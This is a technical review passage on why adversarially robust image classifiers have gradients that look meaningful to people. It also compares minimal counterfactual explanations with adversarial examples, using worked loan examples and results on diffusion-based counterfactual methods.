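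Aligning gradients with a single photograph of each class raised robust accuracy from zero to 46.63%, almost as much as the class mean did. This is a reason for doubt, because one photograph of a truck is a crude guide to what makes something a truck, and Ganz and colleagues note that such gradients look like ghostly overlays of two images.

The class-mean target has a simple solution that does not involve perception. If each logit is $f_t(x) = -\tfrac12\|x - r_t\|^2$, its gradient is exactly $r_t - x$, and the classifier is the nearest-centroid classifier, whose boundary Tanay and Griffin treat as untilted. The trained networks did not become nearest-centroid classifiers, since they are far more accurate on photographs, but the extra loss pulls them in that direction. Less tilt would make them more robust whether or not people recognise anything in the gradient.

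The objective also treats each logit separately, so a network can partly satisfy it by adding the same function to every logit. Suppose an image and ten representatives are all equally far from one another. Any two of the ten target directions then have a cosine of 0.5, and their average has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.55} \approx 0.74$ with each. A shared function with a large gradient in that average direction would satisfy much of the alignment term without changing any prediction. It would also add no robustness, so it can't explain the gains. But because a shared function can lower the alignment loss this way, a low loss is poor evidence of an aligned boundary. An objective built on logit differences would avoid this problem.

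### Smaller gradients or better directions

Earlier methods made networks more robust by penalising the length of the gradient, so the gains from Ganz and colleagues' method might also come from smaller gradients. They reply that their loss penalises direction regardless of length. This is true of the formula, since doubling a gradient doesn't change its cosine with the target, but training may still change both direction and length.

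Near a flat boundary, an input's distance to the boundary is the logit difference divided by the length of that difference's gradient. Suppose the difference is 1 and the gradient consists of a recognisable part of length 1 and static of length 5 perpendicular to it. The gradient's length is then $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$, so the distance to the boundary and the gradient's cosine with the recognisable part are both about 0.20. If training removes the static without changing the logit difference, the length, distance and cosine all become 1. A loss that rewards alignment with the recognisable part and one that penalises gradient length would both favour this change, because the static makes up 25/26 of the squared length.

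The relevant quantity is the gradient's length relative to the logit difference, not its length alone, because halving every logit halves both and leaves the boundary where it was. Ganz and colleagues don't report gradient lengths, so their results are compatible with a large reduction in this ratio. Where the boundary is nearly flat, a network can't become more robust unless this ratio falls.

Penalising the length of gradients can make them more aligned, contrary to Ganz and colleagues' claim that the earlier work on gradient length neither promoted nor exhibited aligned gradients. Tsipras and colleagues say that Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised gradient length in 2018, obtained more human-aligned gradients, as well as adversarial examples of digits and letters that resembled the target class. Srinivas and colleagues' networks with a length penalty also became more aligned over part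 of the range. Rewarding alignment probably also shortens the gradient.

Two controls would help separate the effects. The first is a network trained with a length penalty until its ratio of gradient length to logit difference matches that of a score-based network. If it is equally robust but its gradients look worse, recognisable gradient directions do not explain the robustness. The second is a network trained with the same cosine loss but with smooth, meaningless patterns as targets. If it also becomes robust, the benefit comes from suppressing static in the gradients rather than from making them recognisable to a person.

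## Why robust training aligns gradients with perception

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why a robust classifier's gradient adds stripes to a horse while a standard classifier's gradient adds noise. Robust training may straighten a boundary that tilts toward the data, make the classifier ignore changes that lead away from natural images, or remove features that predict the label but that people can't see. These explanations overlap but differ on how gradients change as robustness increases and whether better gradients must reduce accuracy.

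### Straightening a tilted boundary

In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) build on Tanay and Griffin's idea of boundary tilting and conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions in which the data vary little. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so when the boundary is tilted, the gradient points away from the data. Once the tilt is removed, the gradient points along the data towards the other class.

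One test of the idea used two normally distributed classes in the plane. A small network had a tilted boundary after standard training, a less tilted one after training against a weak attack, and a nearly vertical one after training against a strong attack.

For images they measured how far adversarial examples lie from the data manifold. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained a generative model whose encoder compresses an image and whose decoder rebuilds it. The distance of an image $x$ from the manifold is then roughly

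$$d(x) = \|x - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x))\|_2.$$

On all three datasets, adversarial examples for robust networks were closer to their reconstructions than those for standard networks, and training with stronger attacks reduced the distance further. This fits the conjecture, but a decoder that can't reproduce fine-grained noise will produce a short distance for any smooth perturbation, natural or not. Kim and colleagues also excluded attacks that failed to change the prediction, so the results for robust networks may come mostly from images on which those networks were easy to fool.

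Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for their Gaussian model with class means $\pm\mu$. The gradient of the classifier's score is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance that the classifier has learned. Their Theorem 3 concerns the cosine between this gradient and the difference between the class means, which is 1 when the two point the same way. For the least favourable $\mu$, the cosine is

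$$\frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1+\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest learned variance divided by the smallest. Robust training makes the learned variances more equal, so $\kappa$ falls and the worst-case cosine rises.

In the earlier example, the means were $\pm(1, 0.1)$ and the standard deviations 1 and 0.01. The optimal weights are $(1, 1000)$, so the cosine is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1000}{\sqrt{1.01}\,\sqrt{1 + 1000^2}} \approx 0.10.$$

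The cosine rises as the attack in training gets stronger:

| Typical length of attack | Weights, scaled | Cosine with class difference | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimal classifier) | (1, 1000) | 0.10 | almost 100% |
| 0.027 | (1, 73) | 0.11 | almost 100% |
| 0.096 | (1, 9.2) | 0.21 | 97.2% |
| 0.32 | (1, 1.15) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| nearest-centroid classifier | (1, 0.1) | 1 | 84% |

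Theorem 3 compares only worst cases, and Ilyas and colleagues remark that, beyond two dimensions, the gradient need not move closer to the class difference in every problem. But their own formula for the learned covariance seems to guarantee that it does. Let $p_k$ be the share of $\mu$'s squared length along axis $k$ of the data, and $a_k$ one divided by the learned variance there. The cosine is

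$$\frac{\sum_k p_k a_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k a_k^2}}.$$

A stronger attack brings every pair of learned variances closer in ratio, which can only raise this fraction.

However, the theorem is not about perception. In this model the gradient moves towards the difference between the class means, and for photographs the average dog minus the average cat is a blur. The model is also linear, so its gradient has the same direction at every input, whereas a robust network's gradient adds stripes wherever the horse is in the image.

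### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas and colleagues begin with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives the exact probability of each class for every input. They use a mask to divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The distractor has the same distribution in every class, and the mask assigns as few pixels as possible to the signal. If cats and dogs appear equally often in front of every kind of background, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The signal manifold is what remains of the data manifold after the mask removes the distractor. In this example, moving along it changes the animal but not the background.

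By Bayes' rule, with all classes equally common, the gradient of the optimal classifier for class $i$ is

$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid j).$$

At a background pixel, $\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$ has the same value $d$ for every class $j$. The gradient of the optimal classifier's log-probability for a class is that class's value minus the probability-weighted average over all classes, so at a background pixel it is $d - d = 0$. The gradient therefore lies on the signal manifold. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on this manifold.

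This proof requires that the distractor carry no further information about the class once the signal is known, which is a stronger condition than the definition provides. In the earlier example where two coordinates shared the same noise, the second coordinate had the same distribution in both classes, so it would count as a distractor. Yet the best classifier used $x_1 - 100x_2$, which depends mostly on the second coordinate. Grass in a photograph could similarly help a classifier judge the colour of the fur if the colour of the grass shows how yellow the light is.

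The link to robustness comes from splitting random noise $u$ into a part along the manifold and a part $u_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. A classifier is relatively off-manifold robust if the perpendicular part has little effect on its output $f$. For very weak noise, Srinivas and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]} = \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2},$$

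where $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold. If the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the manifold runs along the first axis, both sides equal 16/25. The theorem therefore turns a question about gradients into one about robustness, but it doesn't explain why robust training should reduce sensitivity off the manifold in particular. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* summarises the account as if training aimed for more robustness off the manifold than on it, but the usual attacks and penalties treat all directions alike.

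Srinivas and colleagues argue that the ordinary loss determines which part of the gradient robust training shrinks first. A penalty on the gradient's squared length is the sum of penalties on its on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Shrinking the on-manifold part makes the training images harder to classify. Shrinking the off-manifold part does not make them harder to classify, so training can shrink it first. In a linear model, weight decay has the same effect and removes any part of the weights perpendicular to all the data. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks and that the argument is inexact where the signal manifold differs from the data manifold.

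### Too little, suitable and too much robustness

To test this, they used the CIFAR-10 networks from the previous section, trained with increasing amounts of adversarial training, smoothing or gradient penalty. They used an autoencoder to get 128 manifold directions at each image, then added random noise along these directions or perpendicular to them and measured how much the network's output changed.

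With little or no robust training, the networks responded more to off-manifold than to on-manifold noise. As robustness increased, the response to off-manifold noise fell while the response to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, the on-manifold response fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. These changes happened in the same order for all the training methods.

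Srinivas and colleagues divide the networks into three groups. Weakly robust networks are accurate but sensitive off the manifold, and their gradients look like static. "Bayes-aligned" networks are accurate and relatively insensitive off the manifold, and their gradients most resemble a diffusion model's score. Excessively robust networks are insensitive even to changes that turn one natural image into another, so they lose both accuracy and alignment. The researchers suggest that networks shouldn't be trained to be more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier, and point out that standard benchmarks count robustness in all directions equally.

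The order of events supports the account, but a lower response to off-manifold noise is not enough to put a gradient on the manifold. If a network responds equally to weak noise of the same length on and off the manifold, only 128/3072, or 4.2%, of its gradient's squared length lies along the manifold, the same share expected for a random direction. For this share to reach one half, the on-manifold response must be $\sqrt{2944/128} \approx 4.8$ times the off-manifold response.

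The measure of alignment may also carry no information about the decision boundary. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients of all ten logits and compared the sum with the score of an unconditional diffusion model. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change this sum without changing any prediction. They found the same pattern using only the gradient of the predicted class's logit, but adding a shared function can change that gradient too.

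A test with a known distractor avoids both problems. The researchers placed a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. Robust training seems to concentrate a network's sensitivity on the signal, at least where a simple mask can separate the signal from the rest of the image.

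### Dropping features that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features suggests a simpler explanation. A standard network's gradient points in the direction that raises the class score most per unit of length, and that direction includes faint patterns that predict the class. If adversarial training makes the network stop using those patterns, the remaining features are ones that a small change can't reverse, and people tend to use such features too. On this view, a standard network's gradient accurately shows what the network relies on, even though people can't interpret it.

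This is a problem for Srinivas and colleagues' hypothesis. By their definition, a non-robust feature that predicts the label is part of the signal. A Bayes-optimal classifier would therefore use it, and the classifier's gradient would lie on the signal manifold but still look like noise to people. In the Gaussian example, both coordinates are signal, but the optimal classifier's gradient is almost entirely along the second, where the classes differ by only 0.2.

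Srinivas and colleagues' definition of the optimal classifier obscures this difficulty. Natural images alone don't determine what the best classifier does off the manifold, so they use a noisy version of the data, and noise masks faint features. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both coordinates of the Gaussian example raises the cosine between the best classifier's gradient and the class difference from 0.10 to 0.93. The noise level therefore determines which features matter to the best classifier. The researchers chose the noise levels for their reference gradients by where the diffusion model's estimates looked best, although they did so before making any comparisons.

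### Which evidence separates the explanations

The three accounts make these predictions:

| Explanation | As robustness increases | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Less tilt | The gradient keeps moving towards the difference between the classes | A loss only if the tilt carried signal |
| Less sensitivity off the manifold | Alignment rises, then falls once the network ignores on-manifold changes | No loss until alignment peaks |
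| Fewer non-robust features | Alignment rises as the features disappear | A loss, unless other features carry the same information |

Many observations fit all three explanations. For instance, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reports that the gradients of adversarially trained face classifiers traced the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face throughout an attack. We should expect this whether robust training straightens the boundary, makes the network ignore noise, or leaves it without non-robust features.

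The peak in alignment at intermediate robustness favours the off-manifold account, the only one that predicts it directly. The tilt account is compatible with the peak, because a gradient may look less like part of an image as it approaches a blurred difference of averages. Kim and colleagues found no such peak, but their result doesn't contradict it, because they tested whether a gradient finds useful pixels, not whether it looks like anything recognisable. They replaced the CIFAR-10 pixels that a gradient ranked as most important with a constant value, trained a new network on the altered images and measured how far its accuracy fell, with a larger fall meaning a better gradient. They also ran the reverse test, replacing the least important pixels. Gradients scored better the stronger the attack used in training, except for the plain gradients of $\ell_2$-trained networks in the reverse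 test.

In the same experiments, accuracy fell almost steadily as the gradients improved, as expected if training were removing predictive features. But Aggarwal and colleagues' network with the smallest perturbation limit had recognisable gradients and lost no accuracy. This favours the explanation that training removes useless sensitivity, whether described as tilt or as off-manifold response. The evidence isn't decisive, because a network can lose a predictive feature without losing accuracy if other features carry the same information, and CIFAR-10 networks trained without fine detail lost only a few points of accuracy.

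In the Gaussian example, by contrast, better alignment required a large loss of accuracy. When training against an attack lowered accuracy very little, the cosine rose only from 0.10 to 0.11. When the tilt was pure noise, as with the weights $(1, 10)$ in a problem like Tanay and Griffin's, straightening the boundary raised the cosine from 0.10 to 1 with no loss of accuracy. The most useful number to collect is therefore how much accuracy a network loses for a given gain in alignment, preferably with alignment measured from logit differences.

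Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on "robustified" images, from which non-robust features had been removed, in the ordinary way, with no attack or penalty. Examining the gradients of those networks would provide another test. If the gradients are recognisable, changing the features in the data is enough to produce alignment, and the robustness penalty that Srinivas and colleagues rely on isn't necessary. If they look like noise, removing non-robust features from the training images doesn't explain alignment. The test could use an existing control set of images made with a standard network.

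### Far from natural images

All this evidence comes from gradients at or near natural images. Salvatore and colleagues searched from random noise to draw samples from the regions that networks assign to each class. These samples lie much farther from natural images, and for most robust networks and classes they still look like noise.

Recognisable images appeared only in the classes whose regions had the lowest estimated dimension. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, these classes were horse, dog and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, compared with about 10 for natural images. A dog and a horse were recognisable in a network with 60.04% robust accuracy, and nothing was recognisable in one with 43.21%. Samples from the more robust ImageNet networks showed textures, parts of objects and patches of coherent colour. The researchers made these judgements by looking at the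 samples.

They also tested whether the samples vary in the same directions as natural images. They compared the $k$ perpendicular directions that account for 90% of the variance in natural images of a class with the $k$ directions in which the network's samples vary most. The alignment score is the average cosine of the angles between the two sets, after pairing their directions as closely as possible. Standard networks scored no higher than random directions, and the most robust networks scored only slightly higher. Including more of the network's directions raised the score by almost the same amount as expected by chance.

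Standard networks were bound to score low, because their samples are little more than the starting noise. The low score of robust networks is more surprising, particularly because their samples resemble natural images in another respect. In natural images, power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of spatial frequency. Power also falls with frequency in a robust network's samples, though less steeply, while in a standard network's samples it is the same at all frequencies. The discrepancy may arise because the alignment score ignores the average sample. If the search adds much the same horse-like pattern to every starting image, that pattern affects the samples' power spectrum but not the directions in which they vary.

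Salvatore and colleagues see the compression of whole class regions as evidence against explaining vulnerability by non-robust features alone. But a network that relied on fewer features could produce the same compression. Suppose the search leaves the starting noise, with its total variance of 256, in place and adds a total variance of 300 spread over 50 directions that the network responds to. The participation ratio falls from 3,072 to about 165, even though the network ignores all other directions and its class region has not narrowed.

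### Why a good gradient can lead to a bad image

A classifier's gradients can look right near photographs even if its class regions consist mostly of noise. Suppose that images are points in a plane, that natural images lie along the first axis, and that the second coordinate represents static. If a classifier uses only the sign of the first coordinate, its gradient is parallel to the manifold of natural images at every point. Following the gradient from the natural image $(-1, 0)$ leads to $(1, 0)$, a natural image of the other class. Following it from $(-1, 5)$ leads to $(1, 5)$, which is as unnatural as the starting point. Because the classifier ignores the second coordinate, following its gradient neither adds nor removes static.

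Perfect off-manifold robustness thus makes a class region extend without limit off the manifold. To reject noisy images, the classifier's confidence would have to fall as static increases, and it has no class for "none of these". People can recognise a horse under a fair amount of static, so the set of images they would call a horse also extends in nearly every direction. Salvatore and colleagues compare the network with the much smaller set of natural images.

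Leftover starting noise can't be the whole explanation. Uniform noise adds the same variance in every direction, so if the search moved mainly along natural directions, the alignment scores should still be well above chance. The gradient probably also points in less natural directions far from the data, where the classifier was never trained. Subtracting the starting noise from each sample would show how much each cause contributes. A recognisable remainder would mean that the gradient still pointed in natural directions and only the noise obscured the image.

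The stopping rule also matters. When Ilyas and colleagues built robustified images from noise, they ran 10,000 steps to match all the outputs of the robust network's second-to-last layer to those of a real photograph. The results resembled the original photographs, whereas those from a standard network did not. Reaching 90% confidence is easier, and a search for it stops at the first point that reaches that level.

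Robust classifiers' decision boundaries can differ from people's, even among images that look fairly natural. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched the output of BigGAN for images on which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagree, for example where one labels the image a lion and the other a race car. They made 1,008 such images using four classifiers and eight classes, and ten people chose between the two classes for each image. Each classifier matched individual participants' answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

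The near-chance figure largely results from the design. The two classifiers compared on each image always disagree, and every human answer matches exactly one of them, so the average over all four classifiers has to be 50%. The figure does show that none of the four agrees with people much more often than the others. A more informative result is that 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Those 17 classifiers share part of the human boundary, although images chosen to make robust networks disagree are harder for them than ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues compared only the classifiers' answers with people's, so a classifier's gradients might still look right on images it classifies differently from people.

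## Minimal counterfactual perturbations as explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for a classifier to decide otherwise. For example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 might learn that the bank would have accepted her at £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations for automated decisions about people. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without organisations having to reveal how their classifiers work.

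### The same search under another name

To find the altered input $x'$ for an original input $x$, Wachter and colleagues solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $f(x')$ is the classifier's score, $y'$ is the desired score and $d$ is a distance. In practice they find the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then raise $\lambda$ and repeat until the score is close enough to $y'$. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta)$, which also combines the size of the change with a weighted penalty for not reaching the desired answer. The main difference between the penalties is that the squared one also discourages overshooting $y'$.

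Wachter and colleagues described DeepFool's perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name", but they gave two reasons why adversarial examples make poor explanations. Attacks use unsuitable distance measures, which favour small changes to many variables, and the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible world.

Their own distance adds up the absolute changes and divides each one by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between the feature's values and their median:

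$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

Changing a feature that varies widely in the data therefore adds less to the distance. Minimizing a sum of absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the counterfactual easier to describe.

"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" shows how much the choice of distance matters, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The search looked for the smallest change that would give a student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, it mostly changed the grade average, because thatVaries over a much smaller numerical range than the exam score. One student with an average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4. When the distance was divided by each feature's spread, the student would have needed only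 2.9 and a better exam score.

The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and the search returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran it twice, with race fixed at 0 and at 1, and kept the closer counterfactual. The counterfactuals for black students then always changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, since the same network produced both results.

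### A loan that depends on an account code

Suppose a bank's classifier uses two standardised features, so that one unit is one standard deviation. They are income, $x_1$, and an incidental numeric code, $x_2$, that the bank assigned when the customer opened the account. The weights are $w = (1, 3)$ and the constant is $b = -2$. The bank lends if the score $x_1 + 3x_2 - 2$ is at least zero. An applicant at $(0.5, 0.2)$ has a score of $0.5 + 0.6 - 2 = -0.9$, so the bank refuses.

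By the flat-boundary formula, the nearest change is $\frac{0.9}{1^2 + 3^2}(1, 3) = (0.09, 0.27)$. It takes the applicant to $(0.59, 0.47)$, where the score is exactly zero. She could also reach the boundary by changing only one feature:

| Change | Income | Account code | $\ell_2$ length | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest in $\ell_2$ | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.285 | 0.36 |
| Code only | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
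| Income only | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The account code makes up 90% of the squared length of the nearest change. This shows that the classifier relies mainly on something irrelevant to whether the applicant can repay, and she could use it to contest the decision. The nearest change is useless as advice, because she can't choose her account code. She can act on the income-only change, which requires her to earn £9,000 more if a standard deviation of income is £10,000.

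If both features have the same MAD, the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend selects the code-only change. This sparser explanation is simpler and shows the classifier's reliance on the code more clearly, but it gives the applicant no usable advice. To give advice, the bank would have to forbid changes to the code, which is equivalent to giving them infinite weight in the distance. The applicant would then learn something true about income, but not that the code mattered more. Contesting a decision and improving one's chances therefore require different distances, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

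### The true label and the tolerance for distance

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that two properties distinguish them. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual explanation only needs a classification different from the original input's, whether or not it is correct. A counterfactual explanation should also be as close as possible to the original input, but an adversarial example need not be as close.

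Freiesleben also uses a loan application as an example. A bank might explain a refusal by telling the applicant that it would have accepted her with a €5,000 higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan. She could instead trick the classifier into accepting her, without any change in her finances, by claiming two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check.

By this criterion, whether a change is adversarial can depend on facts outside the classifier's input. Suppose the applicant in the worked example gets the account code that leads the classifier to approve her loan. If she would repay it, the approval is correct and the change is only a counterfactual, but if she would default, the same two numbers are an adversarial example.

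The criterion is clear for photographs and digits, where people can say what the right answer is, but less clear for loans. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) point out that when an institution uses a prediction to make a decision, the prediction creates the outcome, and no independent truth remains to check it against. For example, if a bank refuses an applicant, no one can observe whether she would have repaid.

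The tolerance for distance separates the two concepts less well. PGD accepts any change within its limit, but DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for the shortest one, and researchers call their results adversarial examples too. If DeepFool adds static to a photograph of a cat until a network classifies it as a dog, the result is misclassified and about as close to the original as the method can get, so it meets the definitions of both an adversarial example and a counterfactual. Freiesleben's account explains what attackers and applicants want from the search, but not why a higher salary makes sense to people as a reason and static does not.

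### The meaning of the changed variables

Browne and Swift start from this puzzle and reject both of Wachter and colleagues' answers. Su and colleagues had shown that changing a single pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify an image. If adversarial examples explained poorly only because they make small changes to many variables, this sparse change should be a good explanation, but people learn nothing from it. Browne and Swift also find the appeal to possible worlds unconvincing, because printed adversarial images still fool classifiers when someone photographs them with a poor camera, and manipulated pictures are common in the real world.

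Their own answer is that the changed variables must mean something to the person who receives the explanation, as income and grades do and the brightness of one pixel doesn't. The explanation need not make the decision look reasonable. A counterfactual showing that a hiring decision depended on an applicant's race is a good explanation, even though it is a reason to disregard the decision. The account code passes this test for the same reason.

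However, a clear meaning doesn't distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. In Freiesleben's example about pets, the feature has a clear meaning, but lying about it is still an attack. Browne and Swift distinguish changes that people can understand from changes that they can't, but both kinds can be adversarial.

Minimal counterfactuals are hard to use as explanations for image classifiers, because a perturbation that looks like static can carry non-robust features. A counterfactual made of such features may correctly show what the classifier relies on, but in a form people can't interpret. Browne and Swift conclude that explaining deep networks will require finding out what their hidden layers represent. Most researchers who make counterfactual images have instead changed the search so that it returns something people recognise.

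### When the two searches give the same answer

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the methods mathematically for classifiers that are linear near the input. They put the weight $\lambda$ on the distance instead of the score, so a smaller $\lambda$ now means that reaching the target score matters more. With squared $\ell_2$ distance, Wachter and colleagues' method gives the change

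$$\delta = \frac{m}{\lambda + \|w\|_2^2}\, w,$$

where $m$ is the gap between the target score and the present one. (Pawelczyk and colleagues write this with a matrix inverse, but it simplifies.) DeepFool's step to the boundary is the same expression without $\lambda$. Carlini and Wagner's attack also moves the input along $w$, by an amount that depends on its constant $c$.

For the loan applicant, $m = 0.9$ and $\|w\|_2^2 = 10$. With $\lambda = 1$, the counterfactual method changes her features by $(0.082, 0.245)$. Her score rises to −0.08, so the bank still refuses the loan. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the change approaches DeepFool's $(0.09, 0.27)$. The paper gives $\lambda = \|w\|_2^2/(\|w\|_2^2 - 1)$ as the value at which the methods agree exactly, but this can't be right, because here that value is 10/9, which moves the applicant only 90% of the way to the boundary.

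Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove upper bounds on how far apart the results can be. For a target score of zero, the distance between the counterfactual and DeepFool's example is at most

$$\left\| \frac{m}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{w w^\top}{\lambda + \|w\|_2^2}\right) - \frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\, I \right\| \, \|w\|,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the loan example with $\lambda = 1$ and $\ell_2$ norms, the bound is 2.56. The actual gap is 0.026, about a hundredth of that, and the boundary itself is only 0.285 away. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the gap disappears while the bound grows without limit. The bound is so loose because the matrix norm also counts directions perpendicular to $w$, in which neither method moves. The formulas for the two changes are therefore more informative than the theorem that compares them.

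Some methods search only among inputs that a generative model can produce, so that the counterfactual looks like natural data. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared two of these, C-CHVAE, introduced as a way to explain decisions, and NAE, introduced as an attack. The two methods minimise the same objective if they use the same generative model and every feature is allowed to change. In experiments on data that included lending and criminal justice, these two methods produced more similar results than the other pairs of methods did. Keeping a counterfactual close to natural data therefore doesn't make it an explanation rather than an attack.

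### Keeping static out of counterfactual images

The simplest way to get a readable change is to explain a robust classifier, because following its gradients adds features that people recognise to the input. This method needs no second model, but it can't explain the many standard classifiers already in use.

For standard classifiers, a well-known method called ACE filters the classifier's gradient through a diffusion model. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, describe its main parts, which work together as follows:

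1. Add random noise to the current image, and let the diffusion model remove it.
2. Give the cleaned image to the classifier and compute the loss for the target class, plus a penalty for distance from the original image.
3. Trace the gradient back through the cleaning steps to the image, and move the image along it.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3, then restore the original pixels in regions that did not need to change.

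The added noise hides faint static, and the diffusion model mostly leaves it out when cleaning the image. Changing the static therefore hardly affects the cleaned version, so the backpropagated gradient contains little static and mostly consists of changes that survive cleaning, such as a different mouth or hair colour.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (January 2026) uses a path instead of a filtered gradient. Its method, PCG, needs a generator $g$, which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image, and an adversarially trained network, whose layers' outputs $h_k$ serve to measure how much the image changes. A path of codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$ runs from the original image to an image of the target class. Its cost is

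$$E = \frac{T}{2} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \sum_k w_k \big\| h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i)) \big\|_2^2,$$

where $w_k$ stops large layers from dominating. The search begins with an arbitrary photograph of the target class, such as a dog if the original is a cat. For 200 steps it keeps both ends fixed and makes the path between them as cheap as possible. For another 300 steps it also moves the far end, adding the explained classifier's loss with growing weight. Every 50 steps it looks along the path for the point closest to the original that the classifier already assigns to the target class, and makes that point the new end. The dog thus moves back towards the cat for as long as the classifier keeps answering "dog".

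The formula for $E$ tends to favour adversarial directions, although the researchers say it penalises them. A change that barely affects the robust network's layers adds almost nothing to $E$, and robust networks are the ones that respond least to static. Suppose $x_1$ is the shape of an animal's ears, $x_2$ is a faint texture, and the explained classifier has the weights of the loan example, $(1, 3)$. If the robust network responds only to the ears, the way across the boundary with the lowest $E$ is to change the texture by 0.3, which adds nothing. Real robust networks do respond a little to static, especially in their early layers, but $E$ alone would still favour an adversarial example. It must mainly be the generator and the photograph at which the path began that keep the search from finding one. The researchers call this starting point critical.

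### Tests with planted shortcuts

Many evaluations of counterfactual images reward realism and closeness to the original. Bender and colleagues object that a crude image that reveals what the classifier uses is worth more than a beautiful one that doesn't. They therefore tested methods on classifiers with known faults, which they created by planting a shortcut in the training data:

- **Faces:** the task is to recognise a smile, and a small copyright tag in the corner of the photograph tends to go with smiling.
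- **Squares:** the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background goes with it and is easier to see.
- **Tissue samples:** the task is to tell malignant from benign tissue, but all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

A simulated user who knows the correct features used each method's counterfactuals to correct the training data. The researchers then retrained the classifier and tested it on images without the shortcut. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining removed, and it can be high only if the counterfactuals reveal the shortcut. The table shows how often each method changed the classifier's answer and the resulting gain for ResNet-18 classifiers. SCE is Bender and colleagues' own method, and DiME and FastDiME are two other methods that use diffusion models.

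| Method | Faces: answers changed | Faces: gain | Squares: answers changed | Squares: gain | Tissue: answers changed | Tissue: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 37.8% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 7.0% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 3.0% | 31.9% | 9.3% | 93.0% | −3.8% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 8.3% | 24.0% | −3.3% | 77.5% | 16.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 53.0% | 22.0% |

DiME changed the classifier's answer for 93% of the tissue samples, yet retraining with its counterfactuals made the classifier slightly worse. Changing the answer is therefore poor evidence that a counterfactual shows what the classifier uses. SCE had the highest gain in all three tasks, but using its counterfactuals removed less than a quarter of the errors on tissue samples.

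SCE differs from ACE mainly in using the gradient of a second network, which is trained to imitate the classifier. The training uses adversarial examples and blended images to make the copy's gradients smoother. SCE then follows the copy's gradient, filtered through a diffusion model, until the original classifier's prediction changes. Any further counterfactual for the same image must change something else. For a classifier of blond hair, SCE produced one image with darker hair and another with altered male or female features, which suggests that the classifier was using sex as a shortcut.

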